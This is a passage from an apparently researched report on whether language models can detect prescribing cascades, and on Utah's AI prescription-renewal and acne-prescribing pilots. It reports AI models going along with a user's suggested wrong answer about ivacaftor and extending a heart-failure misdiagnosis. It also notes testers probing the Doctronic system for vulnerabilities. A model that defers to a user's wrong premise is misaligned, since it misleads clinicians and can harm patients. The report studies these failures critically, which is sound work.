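A language model's review is limited by what people write in the notes. If Mrs Allen's nurse had not mentioned the tight shoes, the model would have had no evidence of swelling before May. Doctors often leave out their reasoning too. Growdon and colleagues read 120 veterans' records and found that 47 did not mention a possible cause of the swelling.

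Drugs that patients buy themselves are often missing from the record as well. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite a US study in which researchers inspected what participants took instead of relying on a questionnaire. Over two years, 84% used at least one supplement, and supplements made up around 30% of all their pills. The participants were healthier and better off than average, so the figures may not apply to all older people. Still, a model that reads only the record could miss a large part of what a patient takes.

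A model may treat missing information as evidence that nothing happened. If a man's notes don't mention ibuprofen, the model may conclude that no drug has raised his blood pressure. It would be better for the model to suggest that the doctor ask him about painkillers. Someone still has to ask the patient, as the Amsterdam pharmacists did when they phoned people who had just started a drug.

### Three AI services and one real cascade

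One experiment tested language models on a prescribing cascade, but with only one patient. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, took a published case report and asked three medical AI services what to do next.

The patient was 87 and had heart failure, an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure and low potassium. Her five drugs included diltiazem, furosemide and potassium chloride. Diltiazem, a calcium channel blocker, can cause swelling. Furosemide treats swelling but lowers potassium, which potassium chloride replaces. The three drugs could therefore form a prescribing cascade, with the second and third each treating a side effect of the one before. Her feet were swollen, she was unsteady on her legs and she did not always take her medicines. A recent scan showed her heart was pumping more weakly than before.

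Her physician recognised the cascade, replaced diltiazem with losartan, lowered the furosemide dose and switched another drug to a once-daily version. According to Kaul and Khurshid, this successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling.

None of the AI services identified the cascade. OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical publications and guidelines, recommended raising furosemide from 40 mg to 80 mg a day or more and adding two other drugs. ChatGPT for Healthcare suggested a temporary increase in furosemide. ChatGPT for Clinicians was more cautious about furosemide because the patient was unsteady and had low potassium. It also recommended stopping diltiazem, but only because the drug can be dangerous for a weakened heart, not because it can cause swelling. Stopping it might well have cleared the swelling, but her next doctor would have had no reason to think she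 might now need less furosemide.

This was a hard case. The question gave no dates, so it was impossible to tell which drug came first or when the swelling began. The patient also had worsening heart failure, which is a good reason to consider more diuretic, and the drugs that OpenEvidence suggested adding are standard treatments for it. Kaul and Khurshid treat one physician's plan as the correct answer, although they acknowledge that their examples involve "a fair amount of scientific uncertainty".

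They blame the failure on guidelines, which describe how to treat a disease and seldom cover retracing the steps that led to a prescription. That is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same service with and without guidelines. A single case also can't show how often these services miss cascades, or how often they would blame a drug for swelling that it did not cause.

### The NHS evaluation

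A larger study used real patients but did not look for cascades in particular. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. From a test set of 200,000, they chose 300 patients in three groups:

- 100 whose records met at least one of ten standard indicators of unsafe prescribing
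- 100 who met none of the indicators but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP activity
- 100 others who met none of the indicators, half of whom the model had flagged and half of whom it had not

They later excluded 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, leaving 277. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. For each patient, it received a record in date order and produced a list of problems and proposed actions. It could not look anything up. An experienced clinician then checked its output.

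| Clinician's verdict | Patients |
|---|---|
| Problem present: model got all the problems and the action right | 71 |
| Problem present: model got all the problems right, but not the action | 50 |
| Problem present: model got only some of the problems right | 85 |
| No problem: model raised none | 59 |
| No problem: model raised one anyway | 12 |
| Total | 277 |

The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 98.2 to 100%). Its positive predictive value was 94.5%. But it was completely right about only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). These were 59 patients with no problem and 71 of the 206 who had one (34%).

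Three quarters of the sample had a problem, which raises the positive predictive value. If only 10% of patients had one and the model's false alarm rate stayed the same, its positive predictive value would be about 40%.

The perfect sensitivity may also be inflated, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging each case and may have been inclined to agree with it. To estimate this effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. When the model flagged a patient in the first run, it did so again in 96.4% of later runs. When it did not flag a patient in the first run, it gave the same result in only 62.9% of later runs. From these rates, they calculated that the model should agree with the clinician about 87.8% of the time. The actual agreement was 95.7%, which suggests that the first answer influenced the clinician's verdicts.

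A patient counts as found, and so towards the 100%, if the model flags any real problem. A woman on amlodipine and furosemide would still count if the model flagged that she needed a blood test but missed the cascade. The instructions listed seven things for the model to check, including interactions, doses, allergies and missing tests, but not whether one drug was treating the side effect of another.

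The records also contained only coded entries, without free-text notes, so the study could not test a language model's main advantage over a rule. The clinician worked from the same records, and so could not have found a symptom that nobody had coded.

### Failures of context

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 were errors of fact. In the other 153, the model mishandled the patient's circumstances, the way British health care works, or the steps needed to change a treatment safely.

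| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because the patient also took an NSAID, without asking a specialist |
| A guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months before |
| Misunderstanding of normal practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a mistake, when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
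| Wrong facts | 25 | Confusing an angina drug with a calcium channel blocker |
| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

The amitriptyline case is the most encouraging for detecting cascades. A 76-year-old woman had constipation and impaired thinking, and the model flagged amitriptyline, an antidepressant, as a strong blocker of acetylcholine. Such drugs can cause both problems, and a reviewer needs to make this connection before someone prescribes a laxative or a dementia drug for them. In other patients, however, the model often missed a heavy load of these drugs.

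The frail woman's case is more worrying. The model treated four drugs she wasn't taking as omissions. If a doctor had stopped one of them because of a side effect and not coded the reason, following the model's advice could have brought the side effect back. A factual error can also produce a false cascade. For example, a model that mistakes an angina drug for a calcium channel blocker might attribute a patient's swollen ankles to a drug she has never taken.

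Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have caused some of the model's overconfidence. They told the model to propose specific actions, such as stopping a named drug, and not to give vague advice. But when a doctor suspects a cascade, the best first step is often to find out when the symptom began. Better instructions might not be enough, though. The prompt explained that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug to reach the right dose, and the model still reported the ramipril as an error.

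The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One failure, advice to stop verapamil abruptly in a patient who needed it to control heart rate, could have caused severe harm. The clinician rated each failure separately, so the ratings don't include the harm that builds up when one unnecessary drug leads to another.

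The model also did worse with more complex patients, who are most likely to have several possible cascades. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

Newer and stronger models have superseded gpt-oss-120b, so its exact error rates are out of date, but the failures of context may remain. Normand and colleagues found that giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason slightly lowered its score on an automated version of the test, from 0.459 to 0.435. Two models from Google's Gemma family did much worse, although the comparison favoured gpt-oss-120b because the clinician had looked at its output while writing the correct answers.

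### Finding a criterion and applying it

The same gap between spotting a problem and judging the patient appeared in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a Yale-led study that used GPT-4o to review the medicines of older emergency-department patients. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several generations of newer models.

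The model worked in two steps. First it picked out the deprescribing criteria that were relevant to a patient's medication list, and then it decided whether each one applied to that patient. The study measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity (S) and positive predictive value (P):

F1 = 2 × S × P / (S + P)

Pstrągowski and colleagues report that GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.86 on the first step, where 1 is perfect, and did better than trained junior reviewers. On the second step, it scored 0.58. If sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal, this would mean that the model missed 42% of the criteria that applied and that 42% of those it chose did not apply.

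Many of the errors involved criteria with complicated exceptions or records with missing information. The model recommended stopping drugs too often, and in one case it recommended stopping an anticoagulant in a patient with a recent blood clot. Its stated confidence poorly predicted whether it was right.

The British model recommended restarting drugs that a frail patient no longer took, while GPT-4o stopped too many. Designers therefore can't fix the problem just by making models stop drugs more often. A cascade reviewer has to flag amlodipine as suspect in Mrs Allen's case and leave Mrs Brown's furosemide unchanged.

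### Working with a pharmacist or doctor

A person may be able to catch a language model's errors of judgement and benefit from its wide knowledge. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested this in a crossover study that compared the model alone, a pharmacist alone and the two together on 91 error scenarios in 40 invented cases from 16 medical specialties. With the model's help, pharmacists were significantly more accurate at identifying errors that could cause serious harm.

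This result is better than the British and Yale studies might suggest, but the task was different. Someone who invents a case plants the error and usually supplies the facts needed to find it, whereas a real record may contain 15 years of entries and still lack the one that matters. The scenarios also tested prescribing errors in general, so the study can't show whether the pair would trace a reasonable-looking diuretic back to amlodipine.

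Normand and colleagues describe a trial of real consultations in 15 Nairobi clinics, where some clinicians had a safety tool based on GPT-4o in their record software. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than colleagues without it. A doctor who asks about existing drugs is more likely to suspect a cascade, so better history-taking should help. But patients reported similar short-term results whether or not their clinician had the tool.

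### Would a model extend the cascade?

A doctor who has mistaken drug-induced swelling for heart failure may ask a language model how to treat heart failure. If the model accepts the diagnosis in the question and recommends a diuretic, it compounds the doctor's error.

That is close to what happened in the diltiazem case. The question listed heart failure as a diagnosis and asked for "the next steps of treatment", and two of the three services proposed more furosemide. Kaul and Khurshid did not ask what could be causing the swelling, which might have produced a different answer. They also did not remove heart failure from the list to see whether the services would name diltiazem as a possible cause.

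In the British study, the model acted too early in 42 patients, sometimes because it relied on old information without checking that it was still true. In a separate case, it recommended ramipril for a patient whose blood pressure was high at the clinic, before home readings had confirmed the diagnosis. If that patient had been taking an NSAID, the advice could have started one of the nine ThinkCascades.

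In a 2025 experiment that Normand and colleagues cite, researchers changed exam-style medical questions so that the correct choice became "None of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply, in one case from 85% to 60%, and the models often chose a wrong answer from the list. A patient's record can present a similar problem if it lists heart failure, kidney disease and poor circulation as explanations for swelling but doesn't mention amlodipine. Unlike an exam question, though, a record review doesn't limit the model to a fixed set of answers.

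Kaul and Khurshid report another experiment in which models accepted a suggested answer. The case was a woman whose inflamed pancreas had recovered after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the drug's official label and the facts of her case from before treatment, said they believed ivacaftor would be ineffective, and asked if they were correct. Gemini agreed, as did two newer versions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

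All three models answered that the drug might work when Kaul and Khurshid added the published case report. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that relying on the label, which covers only approved uses, caused the error. But the second prompt also left out the suggested answer, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the label from that of the suggestion. A clearer test would change only one at a time.

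Researchers could test a simple precaution. The software would first give the model the symptoms, drugs and dates without the doctor's diagnosis and ask for possible causes, then add the diagnosis and ask about treatment. This might stop the model from settling on heart failure too early, but it would also withhold useful information when the doctor is right.

### What benchmarks reward

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with agreed answers, so a skill that no benchmark measures may get little attention. For example, Zhu and colleagues devised five categories of prescription checks, none of which covers the order in which a patient started taking drugs.

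*RxEval* (2026) comes closer to real prescribing. It follows hospital patients over time and has a model choose a specific drug, dose and route at each point. The wrong options are tailored to the patient, so general drug knowledge isn't enough. It tested sixteen models, and even the strongest overlooked information and made reasoning errors. But a hospital stay usually lasts days, while the swelling from amlodipine typically takes weeks to appear.

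A model's score also depends on which answers the benchmark counts as correct. If the correct answer is the drug the doctor ordered, a model will score well by prescribing furosemide to Mrs Allen. Guidelines have a similar weakness because they mostly recommend which drugs to start. Of the 789 published treatment-related evaluations of language models that Kaul and Khurshid examined, 89% scored answers against guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real patients' outcomes. Without later outcomes, such as swelling that cleared on a lower dose, a benchmark can't reward a model for suspecting the right drug.

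### Rules first, then a model, then a clinician

Rules and language models have different strengths, so a health service could use both. Pstrągowski and colleagues propose a staged review in which software screens dispensing records and ranks the patients, a pharmacist and physician review the highest-ranked patients, and a clinician agrees any change with the patient. A language model could be added between the screening and the review.

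The history rule would first search the prescription dates for suspicious sequences. The model would then read only the flagged patients' notes. For each patient, it would list the entries about the symptom with their dates, the evidence for and against a cascade, and any missing facts. A clinician would check those entries, talk to the patient and decide what to do.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a prescribing cascade. The rule flags 80 of them and 120 other patients. The model keeps 90% of the flagged patients who have a cascade and 25% of those who don't. The clinician then confirms a cascade in 75% of the remaining patients who have one and in 10% of those who don't.

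| Stage | With a cascade | Without a cascade | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 9,900 | – |
| Flagged by the rule | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Kept by the model | 72 | 30 | 71% |
| Accepted by the clinician | 54 | 3 | 95% |

The final list is nearly free of false alarms, but it contains only 54 of the 100 cascades. Each stage keeps most of the cascades it receives, but the fractions multiply (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54). The model cuts the number of records the clinician must read from 200 to 102, but it also removes eight cascades. If it only sorted the records, putting the most likely cascades first, those eight would stay on the clinician's list, but the clinician would have to read all 200 records to be sure of seeing them.

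The model can't find the 20 cascades that the rule missed because it never reads those patients' notes. Giving it everyone's notes would fix that, but the false alarms would be a worse problem. In the British study, the model wrongly flagged 16.9% of patients who had no prescribing problem. At that rate, it would raise about 1,650 false alarms among the 9,780 unflagged patients without a cascade. A service could instead have the model review a small random sample of unflagged records to estimate how many cascades the rule misses.

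The example also assumes that the clinician judges each case independently of the model. The British clinician seems to have leaned towards the model's answers, and a busy pharmacist could easily do the same. If persuasive explanations led the clinician to accept 12 of the 30 false alarms instead of three, the final positive predictive value would drop from 95% to 82%.

Showing the clinician the original notes before the model's conclusion might reduce this effect, but it would not help if the notes were misleading. For example, if a doctor has recorded heart failure without good evidence, that diagnosis may lead both the model and the clinician to dismiss a true cascade.

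### The test that is still needed

Testing whether language models can detect cascades requires records that cover months or years, from patients with confirmed cascades and from similar patients without one. Each patient with a cascade should be matched with one who took the same two drugs at about the same interval and is of similar age and health. A model that looks only at the drugs and dates would then do no better than guessing. The Florida charts that Vouri and colleagues reviewed have roughly this structure, with 35 confirmed cascades and 29 cases that only resembled one, but they cover only one kind of cascade.

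The records given to the model should end on the day the doctor orders the marker drug. If they included later entries, the model could use a normal heart scan or a successful dose reduction that nobody knew about at the time. The reviewers who decide which cases are true cascades should see those later entries, which are often the best evidence, but they should not see the model's answers. The scoring tool that Bryła and colleagues describe could help the reviewers organise the evidence, although it would exclude some recognised reactions.

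Researchers could then change one part of a record at a time and run the model again.

| Change to the record | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Remove the free-text notes | How much the notes help |
| Remove the doctor's diagnosis, or add a wrong one | Whether the model accepts a stated diagnosis |
| Move the first swelling to before the index drug | Whether the model uses the timing |
| Replace the index drug with one that doesn't cause the symptom | Whether the model blames drugs too readily |

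Each version needs several runs, since the British model often gave different answers to the same record. The test would also have to be fairly large, because if a model found 80 of 100 confirmed cascades, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 71 to 87%.

A test set with equal numbers of cascades and look-alikes is useful for comparing models, but it would give a misleading positive predictive value. In the Dutch practices that Doherty and colleagues studied, fewer than a third of the flagged sequences were confirmed cascades. A model that kept 90% of the true cascades and 25% of the look-alikes would have a positive predictive value of 78% on the balanced test set and about 59% among patients like those in the Dutch practices. Before using such a model, a health service would need to test it on its own flagged patients, including those whose notes contain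 almost nothing about the symptom.

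## AI systems that renew and write prescriptions

The language models in those studies only gave advice. In Utah, AI systems now renew prescriptions and write new ones, so they can extend a cascade themselves. State law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited time while a company tests a product and reports its results.

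### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The best-documented programme belongs to Doctronic, a New York company whose chatbot began renewing prescriptions around the start of 2026. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with an option to extend it once. The chatbot can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids and benzodiazepines.

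A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
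4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether she has new side effects or other symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy or, if the case is complex or raises a safety concern, refers her to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can also refer it. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

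Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after the AI has issued it. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the one in the agreement.

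The programme was still in phase one about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one after seven months. According to the status page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities.

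### What 91% agreement measures

In May the state published a datasheet on the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both summarise. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

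| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| AI referred the patient | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Doctors who disagreed with a renewal wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, while those who disagreed with a referral thought the AI had been too cautious.

The datasheet also reports that 97% of recommended renewals were accepted by at least one of two doctors. But the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctors accepted, and had questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83% of all recommended renewals.

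These figures show how often a doctor who sees the information the AI gathered makes the same decision as the AI. If the AI doesn't find out about a patient's swollen ankles, the doctor won't know about them either. The doctor also judges one renewal at a time, so furosemide looks reasonable to renew for a patient who says she takes it for swelling.

An AI system that always agreed with doctors could still miss prescribing cascades, because doctors miss them too. If it had matched the clinicians in the study by Growdon and colleagues, it would have overlooked the gabapentinoid in 116 of the 120 veterans.

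The early results also come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%, by the statistical rule of three.

### How renewals keep a cascade going

Doctronic's AI can renew both amlodipine and furosemide, but it cannot add furosemide for a patient who takes amlodipine. All four drugs taken by the invented 78-year-old (amlodipine, furosemide, oxybutynin and donepezil) are on the list of drugs it can renew. Of the nine ThinkCascades pairs, six have both an index drug and a marker drug on the list. In the other three, the index drug is a benzodiazepine or an antipsychotic, and the list includes no drugs from either class.

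Doctronic proposed the list, which left out injectable drugs and most drugs that need routine blood tests. Before the launch, it removed several riskier drugs on the advice of clinical experts working with the state. These exclusions reduce the danger from individual drugs, but they do little to prevent cascades, because each drug in a cascade may look suitable for routine renewal.

The ban on changing treatment also prevents the AI from correcting a cascade. Only a clinician can lower the dose of amlodipine, and refusing the renewal could leave the patient's blood pressure untreated. Renewing the prescription for 30 days and referring her to a doctor would be safer, because she would have her tablets while the doctor looks into the swelling.

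Whether the programme makes cascades last longer depends on what it replaces. If the patient's own doctor would have examined her ankles before renewing the amlodipine, she misses that check. But many practices approve renewals from a queue with little review, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out. For patients of those practices, a chatbot that asks about side effects could be an improvement.

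### When the questions could expose a cascade

Doctronic's best chance to stop a cascade is before the patient gets the second drug. Swelling on amlodipine appears after about 69 days on average, so a patient whose first 90-day supply is running out may have had swollen ankles for three weeks. If the chatbot asks about swelling and refers her to a doctor, the doctor could lower the dose before anyone prescribes a diuretic. But many first prescriptions include refills, so she may not need a renewal until much later.

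Once she takes furosemide, the same questions may get less useful answers.

| Renewal | A likely answer | What could reveal the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, before furosemide | "My ankles are swollen." | A referral that names amlodipine as a possible cause |
| Amlodipine, after furosemide | "No side effects." The furosemide has reduced the swelling. | A question about drugs she has started since amlodipine |
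| Furosemide | "I take it for swelling, and it works." | The date the swelling began, compared with the date she started amlodipine |

The wording of the questions matters because a patient whose doctor has told her she has heart failure may not think of her swelling as a side effect. She is more likely to mention it if the chatbot asks about her ankles directly. The agreement requires "targeted" questions about symptoms related to the drug, but it doesn't list them.

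The system also has to connect her answers with the order of her prescriptions. Surescripts could supply the dates, but the agreement mentions it only as a way to find the latest prescription. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the system handles patients with several drugs well because it checks interactions at every renewal. But an interaction check is not designed to detect whether one drug led to another being prescribed.

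Finally, the doctor who receives the referral has to recognise the problem. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, a clinician considers whether the drug caused it. He doubts that AI should make that judgement. Under the agreement, possible drug complications should go to a doctor, so the AI only has to notice that a drug may have caused the symptom.

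Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers found 31% of referrals too cautious. But a referral for mild ankle swelling in a patient who otherwise feels well could easily look unnecessary, so tuning could remove the referrals that would expose a cascade. In its datasheet, the state welcomed the caution and said of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

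### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health, another New York company, began issuing new prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), its AI can choose from eight topical drugs, such as creams and gels. Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their medical history. The AI scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy under a clinician's name.

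The programme accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the programme excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, among others. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. The company claims that its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

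Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. After the first 500 patients, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's can start a drug, so it could begin a cascade. The risk is low because little of a drug applied to the skin usually reaches the rest of the body. The most likely reactions are redness, dryness and peeling where the patient put the cream, so she can easily guess the cause. She can also stop using it without much danger, since mild acne doesn't need urgent treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients have weekly check-ins, so they can report a reaction early.

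Some risk remains, because a patient might show her irritated skin to another doctor, who mistakes it for eczema and prescribes a steroid cream. The acne treatment can also be the marker drug, since steroids, testosterone and lithium can all cause acne or a similar rash. To catch this second kind of cascade, the AI has to ask what else the patient takes and when the spots appeared.

The risk would increase if Nolla expanded to drugs that act throughout the body. KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control. Some hormonal contraceptives can raise blood pressure. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned about this kind of "scope creep" in Utah's programmes, in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again.

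### Sampling prescriptions or patients

Both companies plan to eventually have doctors review monthly samples of renewals. If a patient renews amlodipine and furosemide together every 90 days, and doctors review a random 10% of renewals, the chance that both of her renewals are in the same month's sample is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. She renews four times a year, so the chance that reviewers see the pair together at least once in that year is about 4%. If they sample only 5% of renewals, it falls to about 1%.

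A reviewer could spot the cascade from a single renewal if the file listed her other drugs, with when and why each was prescribed. Without those details, each renewal of furosemide for swelling looks normal.

The companies could instead sample 10% of patients and read everything each one had received that year. They would review about the same number of renewals, but a reviewer would have a 10% chance of seeing this patient's two drugs together, instead of 4%. The reviewer would also see all eight of her renewals and how her answers had changed between them.

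### The licensing board's objections

The strongest opposition in Utah has come from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its members called on the state to suspend Doctronic's programme immediately. They said they had learned of the programme only after it went live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. Such patients would include those in a prescribing cascade.

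State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the AI had to screen for side effects. They also objected that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The board later ratified the letter unanimously, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to express concern and urge it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

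The state's reply answers the board's concerns for phase one, but less fully for phase three, when no doctor will look at most renewals.

Doctronic's founders argue that the programme makes patients safer by helping them keep taking their medicines. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to patients not doing so, but for a patient in a cascade, taking every tablet as prescribed prolongs the harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Oskowitz has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which five months of agreement rates can't support. The case for access is more convincing, since 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider by one estimate.

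The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a later meeting with the board, lists the changes the state has since made: the independent evaluation, clearer terms on liability, better access to health records and the removal of one drug. HealthDay reports that the state removed two drugs. In its May memorandum, the state's AI office had recommended taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list.

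The change to health records matters most for cascades. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in the memorandum that a dispensing record can't replace a full health record, which may show blood pressure, test results and why a doctor stopped a drug. It also accepted that this history is most useful in chronic illness, where Doctronic works. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the programme is supposed to help.

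The memorandum also proposed extra questions for patients on anticoagulants, including whether they had recently started an NSAID or aspirin. Asking patients on amlodipine whether they had recently started a diuretic would be just as easy. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the memorandum proposed a blood test and a visit to a doctor by day 90, but it made no such proposal for furosemide, another diuretic on the list.

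Relations with the board appear to have improved. The two sides now have a joint working group, and Nolla met the board before its launch. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### The federal regulator

In the US, states license doctors, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice and therefore a matter for the state. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

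The FDA does not appear to have published a decision on Doctronic. Becker's reported that the agency declined to comment in January, saying the issue was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided the professionals can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA relaxed its guidance on such software in January 2026. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA review. But the exemption doesn't obviously fit a system that renews a drug without a professional's decision, as Doctronic's would for most patients in phase three.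 The FDA may have chosen to leave the matter to Utah, but it could change its mind.

### Supervision by patient history

Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include the number of renewals accepted and refused, the rate of agreement with doctors, complaints, and any harm the company learns about. Later phases add measures such as patient satisfaction and the time each renewal takes. A cascade could easily go unnoticed in all of these, because a patient who mistakes a side effect of amlodipine for a new illness has no reason to complain about the drug.

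Supervision by patient history would instead follow each patient over time and record three things.

| What to record | Possible sources | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New symptoms after a drug is started or its dose raised | Questions at each renewal, clinic notes | Ankle swelling ten weeks after starting amlodipine |
| Later prescriptions from any prescriber, with reasons | Surescripts, health records, the patient | Furosemide from a different doctor, for swelling |
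| Drugs stopped or reduced, and what happened next | Surescripts, health records, the patient | Amlodipine reduced and swelling gone, but furosemide still renewed |

At each renewal, the AI would compare the patient's answers with her previous ones and refer her if a new symptom had been followed by a new drug. Doctronic is well placed to do this because, as Pavelle says, many patients return for second and third prescriptions.

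Surescripts doesn't show over-the-counter drugs, and a missed refill doesn't prove that the patient stopped taking a drug. The chatbot also can't examine her, whereas a pharmacist could check her ankles for swelling. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar point about blood pressure, which a pharmacist can measure before renewing lisinopril but Doctronic's system can't.

The state could then count the patients who started a new drug within six months of reporting a symptom, and the cases in which a doctor had first considered the drugs the patient already took. It could also count the patients who kept renewing a marker drug after stopping the index drug. To judge whether the programme was making cascades more or less common, it would need similar figures for patients who renew through their own doctors. The two groups would have to be comparable, and the state acknowledges in its memorandum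 that nobody yet knows how Doctronic's users differ from other patients.

It would also need far more patients. If 250 of the first 1,250 had recently started a calcium channel blocker, the state would expect only about three extra diuretic prescriptions, based on the Irish rate of about one for every 80 people who start the drug. Three cases are too few for a useful comparison.

Utah has a separate agreement with Legion Health and has approved a plan by August AI to refill medicines for people with long-term conditions. If these programmes combined their patient histories, reviewers could also find a patient who renews amlodipine through one company and furosemide through another.
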